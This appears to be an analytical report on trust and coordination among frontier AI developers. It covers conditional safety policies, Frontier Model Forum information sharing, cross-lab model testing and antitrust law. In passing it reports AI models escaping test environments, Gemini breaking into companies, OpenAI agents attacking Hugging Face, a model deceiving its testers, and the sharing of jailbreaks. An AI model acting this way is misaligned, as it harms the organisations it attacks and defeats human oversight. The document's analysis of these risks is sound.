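Both the old and new versions make Anthropic's safeguards depend on what rivals do, but they have different starting points. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival didn't have equivalent ones, while under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs. Two companies with the old kind of policy would both remain careful until one saw the other slip, whereas two with the new kind could both go on racing even though each would stop if the other did. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in an assurance game, so the starting point can decide which of them happens.

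Conversely, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and can match them at a similar cost. A rival that improves its safeguards therefore has some reason to expect Anthropic to follow, at least where the improvement is affordable.

### Honest condition or advance notice?

Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by PC Gamer). Anthropic acknowledged that no company had yet paused alone and lost ground this way, but thought it likely enough to prepare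 for.

Anthropic had a second reason for changing its policy. Under the old one, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration, which could have hidden the danger from everyone else. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, in which it can admit that the risk is too high without having to stop. Rivals would learn more from an honest report than they would if the company had persuaded itself that a model was below the threshold.

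On a favourable reading, both companies have replaced a promise that rivals had reason to doubt with one they can believe. A company in an assurance game would not hold back alone for long, and saying so is more honest. Making a promise conditional can also discourage cheating. If Alder promises to hold back whatever happens, a rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs can race and get 12 for as long as Alder keeps its word. But if Alder will respond by racing, that rival can expect only 4 once Alder notices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them quietly later. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was negative, came to a similar view.

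On an unfavourable reading, the companies have announced in advance that their restraint will not last. The clauses are public, so it is common knowledge that one reckless developer would release the others from part of their obligations. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition holds. A developer that intended to race would willingly sign either clause, so neither is much evidence of what its author will do.

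In the example at the start of this section, a published rule with an expected penalty of 3 produced a trust threshold of 1/2. If the rule instead allows a company to race when its rival races, a company that uses this exception loses no reputation. Mutual racing is then worth 4 again, while racing against a careful rival is still worth 9. Restraint is the better choice only if 10p is greater than 9p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above 4/5. The exception protects a company from being the only careful one, but the company then needs much more trust before it will be careful at all. A developer that puts p at 70% would hold back under the strict rule but race under the conditional one.

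That argument supports strict rules only if companies will keep them. If a strict rule is so burdensome that the company will drop it when it starts to apply, rivals who foresee this should ignore it from the start. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after less than two and a half years, without ever having paused under it. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments as a result. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without copying the new reports.

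The favourable reading probably describes Anthropic's reasoning better, because the company published its argument along with the change and kept its existing safeguards. But rivals have to judge what Anthropic will do, and an honest condition helps them do that only if they can show that they have met it. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own, and Anthropic's requires confidence that its rivals' safeguards are good enough. Wang and colleagues found it hard to tell from public documents whether companies had any such safeguards at all.

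Since February, Anthropic's conduct has not closely followed the text of its policy. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for a rival to do the same. A competitor that relied on the policy alone would have underestimated Anthropic's willingness to hold back, and could not have known from the policy whether Anthropic would do so again.

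## What do AI developers tell one another in private, and has it helped?

A company's published policy gives its rivals only a rough idea of what it will do. In private, it can tell them much more, including about weaknesses it would not advertise to customers. Six AI developers have had a formal channel for sharing such information since March 2025, and some of them have also tested one another's models or held talks about safety.

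### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about three kinds of risk. The agreement is voluntary, and the companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that passes on a warning may also reveal information about itself.

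| What members share | Examples | How it can help the recipient | What it may reveal about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), poisoned training data | It can check its own model for the same flaw | Its model had the flaw |
| Threats | The identity and methods of people trying to break into models | It can watch for the same attackers | Someone attacked it, perhaps successfully |
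| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help make weapons, hack or operate by itself | It can test its own model for the same ability | How advanced its models are |

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, improving safeguards, designing tests and creating training examples that fill a known gap in a model's safety. A company that receives a jailbreak can follow these rules by passing it only to the engineers who will block it. It is harder to limit how a company uses the news that a rival's model has become much better at hacking, because executives who hear it may consider it when deciding how fast to develop their own models.

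The Forum kept the scope narrow so that specialists would get information they could act on and would keep taking part. The three categories don't include release dates or training plans, so a member could share everything the agreement covers without revealing whether it intends to slow down.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. Forum members share information continuously and by choice, and can include near misses and early signs of trouble. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It wants to keep the two separate because it expects companies to share less if warning a rival frankly could oblige them to tell a regulator. American aviation protects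 pilots who admit mistakes for much the same reason, but NASA publishes their reports, while the Forum's exchanges stay confidential.

### What the Forum claims to have achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum claimed that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

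This is the Forum's assessment of its own work. Neither update gives the number of warnings, describes a flaw that a member fixed because of one, or compares members with other developers. The Forum has good reason not to publish jailbreaks, but it could publish how many its members had exchanged, how many of those worked on a second company's model, and how long the repairs took. Figures like these would also show whether all six companies contribute or whether most only read what others send, as happens in some cybersecurity centres.

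The claim is still plausible. Jailbreaks written for one company's model often work on another's, so a warning can let the recipient learn of a flaw before an attack exposes it. The recipient benefits from fixing the flaw whatever its rivals do, just as chemical companies benefited from preventing accidents.

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of whether private sharing helps. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Google noticed at the time and told the other members, those members had several weeks to check whether their own models could escape a test environment. If Google didn't notice, it had nothing to share, so no agreement could have helped. Outsiders can't tell which happened.

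### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings in August. To make the tests more revealing, they relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would normally block harmful requests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and signs that a model would protect itself or undermine human oversight. It judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to tempt a model into making things up, the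 Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

It is hard to identify a change that either company made because of these results. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model before the results came out and had its own reasons to work on the same problems. The exercise may have done more to build trust. Anthropic had no commercial reason to announce that a competitor's models behaved as well as its own, which made the finding easier to believe. Because both companies published their results, their other rivals could also see that the two had let each other test their models.

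The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had later considered making the arrangement binding. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed the contract earlier that year. It would have let each company send test requests to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and both promised to keep no data from the tests.

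OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have signed the cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan relied on a podcast's account of the news coverage, so this is weak evidence, although the word "Neared" in The Information's headline also suggests that the deal never happened.

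Ehsan suggests some obstacles, based on his own reasoning rather than anything the companies said. A tester might learn trade secrets, or use the other model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If a company released a model after a rival's written warning and the model then did harm, the warning would be powerful evidence in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

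The first two worries seem weaker for this contract, since paying customers could already send requests to the same models. The third is more serious, but it would also make signing informative. Suppose a documented flaw would cost a company 20, and a rival's tests would find one in 5% of a careful company's models and 30% of a careless company's. The expected cost of the tests is then 1 for the careful company and 6 for the careless one. If a reputation for accepting such tests is worth 3, only the careful company will sign. Its signature would be a costly signal, unless careless companies wrongly believe they are careful.

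Even so, a company would learn little from tests on released models about how fast its rival is moving. The proposed contract left out unreleased models, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is hard to sustain because of secret progress before release.

### A common enemy

Developers find it easier to share information when the same outsider threatens them all. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also exchanged information about outside firms, particularly Chinese ones, that were using distillation to copy their models.

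Suppose that a firm needs 3 million answers to train its copy, and that each of three developers investigates any group of accounts that asks for more than 1.5 million. The firm can take 1 million answers from each developer without being investigated. If the developers compare their records, they can see that the accounts took 3 million in total and block them. All three developers gain, because a cheap imitation of Birch's model would also take customers from Alder.

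This kind of cooperation shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information when it suits them, but it is poor evidence that they would slow down together. Each company wants to keep its models from being copied regardless of what the others do, so none of them has to trust the others to give up anything. Preventing copying might make it easier for a leading company to pause, since it would lose less if others couldn't cheaply reproduce its latest model. But it could equally leave the leaders free to race one another.

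### The talks of 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he compared this to cooperation among airlines. Anthropic and Google didn't immediately comment. The Greek trade site InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) notes that Lehane gave no details of the work.

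If the talks had been going on for several weeks, they began before Amodei published his essay, so Altman may already have known roughly what Anthropic wanted when he publicly agreed. Private talks can make a public commitment less risky, because each side can find out how the other will respond before speaking first.

The companies may also want common standards. Rai reports that on 21 September OpenAI called on the US to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI, including systems that can improve themselves. An agreed standard could define what counts as holding back, which earlier promises left vague, but it could also favour the companies that helped to write it.

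### Where antitrust law draws the line

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If one developer tells another about a jailbreak, both can sell safer models, and each still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. If they agree to delay their next models by six months, their customers wait longer than they would under competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections, such as a law that covers joint research, would help only partly.

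In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of attacks and defences differ from information about prices, output, customers and plans. The same reasoning should apply to most warnings about jailbreaks and attackers. Mondaq considers discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation more likely to raise antitrust concerns.

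This is a problem for developers who want to slow down, because to hold one another to a slower pace they need to know how advanced each other's work is and how fast it is moving. That is the information their lawyers would least like them to exchange. Outside evaluators or a government could collect it instead, which would reduce the legal risk but might not remove it if the companies still agreed among themselves on a limit.

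Speaking in public is risky too. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued on 18 September. They argue that Amodei's essay and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an illegal pact, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals can say similar things without making one. But they are treating public statements that could create common knowledge as evidence of collusion. A conditional commitment might look even more like collusion, because it openly invites rivals to do the same.

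### Does anyone need a waiver?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption, and Lehane said the three companies didn't need one to coordinate on safety.

Lehane and Amodei may have had different conversations in mind. Lehane's position is fairly strong if the companies are discussing jailbreaks and testing methods. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is much riskier. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

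Regulators have not been keen on an antitrust exemption for safety work. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one because he thought the companies were asking for protection from new competitors, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

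Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept a defence based on the idea that competition itself was harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe are making a similar argument, so a slowdown they arranged among themselves could be hard to defend. Another contributor preferred direct regulation of AI. If a law required every developer to meet the same safety conditions, developers would not have to agree on anything with each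 other.

Guidance would only partly reassure developers. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that they had not replaced them by July 2026. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance on AI safety. A developer can also ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would restrain only the department, though a court might give it some weight. Customers and state governments could still sue.

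Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As described, the exemption would protect the kinds of exchange already least likely to break the law, and would not cover an agreement to slow down.

It is also unclear whether the exemption will become law. An unnamed person told Bloomberg in September that senators had added it to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured an exemption in the bill earlier in the year, although her headline uses the weaker word "sought". Congress had not settled the final text by the start of December. Lawmakers were by then pushing to use the bill to restrict exports of AI chips, according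 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Dangerous findings and valuable ones

Some findings would be dangerous to share even with a waiver. A reader may learn which steps matter in designing a biological weapon from questions that test whether a model can help with it. A collection of working jailbreaks would help anyone who wants to misuse a model. The Forum considers some tools too hazardous to publish but plans to share them across the industry.

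Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If every company that holds a collection of jailbreaks has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six companies and 33% with twenty. But a developer that isn't told about a jailbreak may keep selling a model that is vulnerable to it. A sender can avoid much of this trade-off when it can share a fix, or a description of what to look for, without revealing the method of attack.

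Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but customers will also pay for it, so its inventor may prefer to keep it secret. The Forum acknowledges that information-sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Those fears probably make members more willing to report attacks by outsiders, which cause little embarrassment, than to admit that their own model deceived its testers. Such an admission would be more useful to a rival deciding whether its own methods are safe.

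### The developers left out

The pilot includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum intends to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Wider sharing matters most if a single careless company could cause a disaster.

Outsiders also worry about losing business. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, illustrates the concern. According to aicentral, its members exchange sensitive technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model that other companies can't use. Restricting the model keeps a strong hacking tool away from criminals,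 but it also gives members an advantage over competitors. Aicentral cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement could break antitrust law.

### Trust inside the group and outside it

Private sharing has probably helped the Forum's members fix flaws, but there is much less reason to think it has led any of them to expect more restraint from the others. Regular exchanges can build trust gradually, since a company that shares a useful warning and later receives one has some evidence that the other company's safety staff are competent and honest. But a company that intends to race would also warn its rivals about criminals who are attacking all of them. A company's prompt admission that its own model had escaped from a test would be more convincing evidence of restraint, because the admission would be embarrassing and might attract regulators.

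This trust may not reach the people who need it. The Forum brings together the technical teams that work on each risk, and they could come to rely on one another while their chief executives remain suspicious. INPO avoided this problem in the nuclear industry by giving its grades directly to the chief executives. The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might also avoid it if the companies' leaders take part, but Lehane did not say who attends.

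Private exchanges also can't build trust in a company that doesn't take part. Suppose Alder will hold back only if it is at least 2/3 confident that both of its rivals, Birch and Cedar, will too. It starts out 60% confident in each and treats their decisions as independent, so it is 36% confident in both. Months of private exchanges then raise its confidence in Birch to 90%, but Cedar doesn't take part. Alder is now 54% confident that both will hold back, so it still races. Cedar has learned nothing about either of them. If it finds out that they are meeting, it can't tell whether they are planning to hold back or to keep it out of the market.
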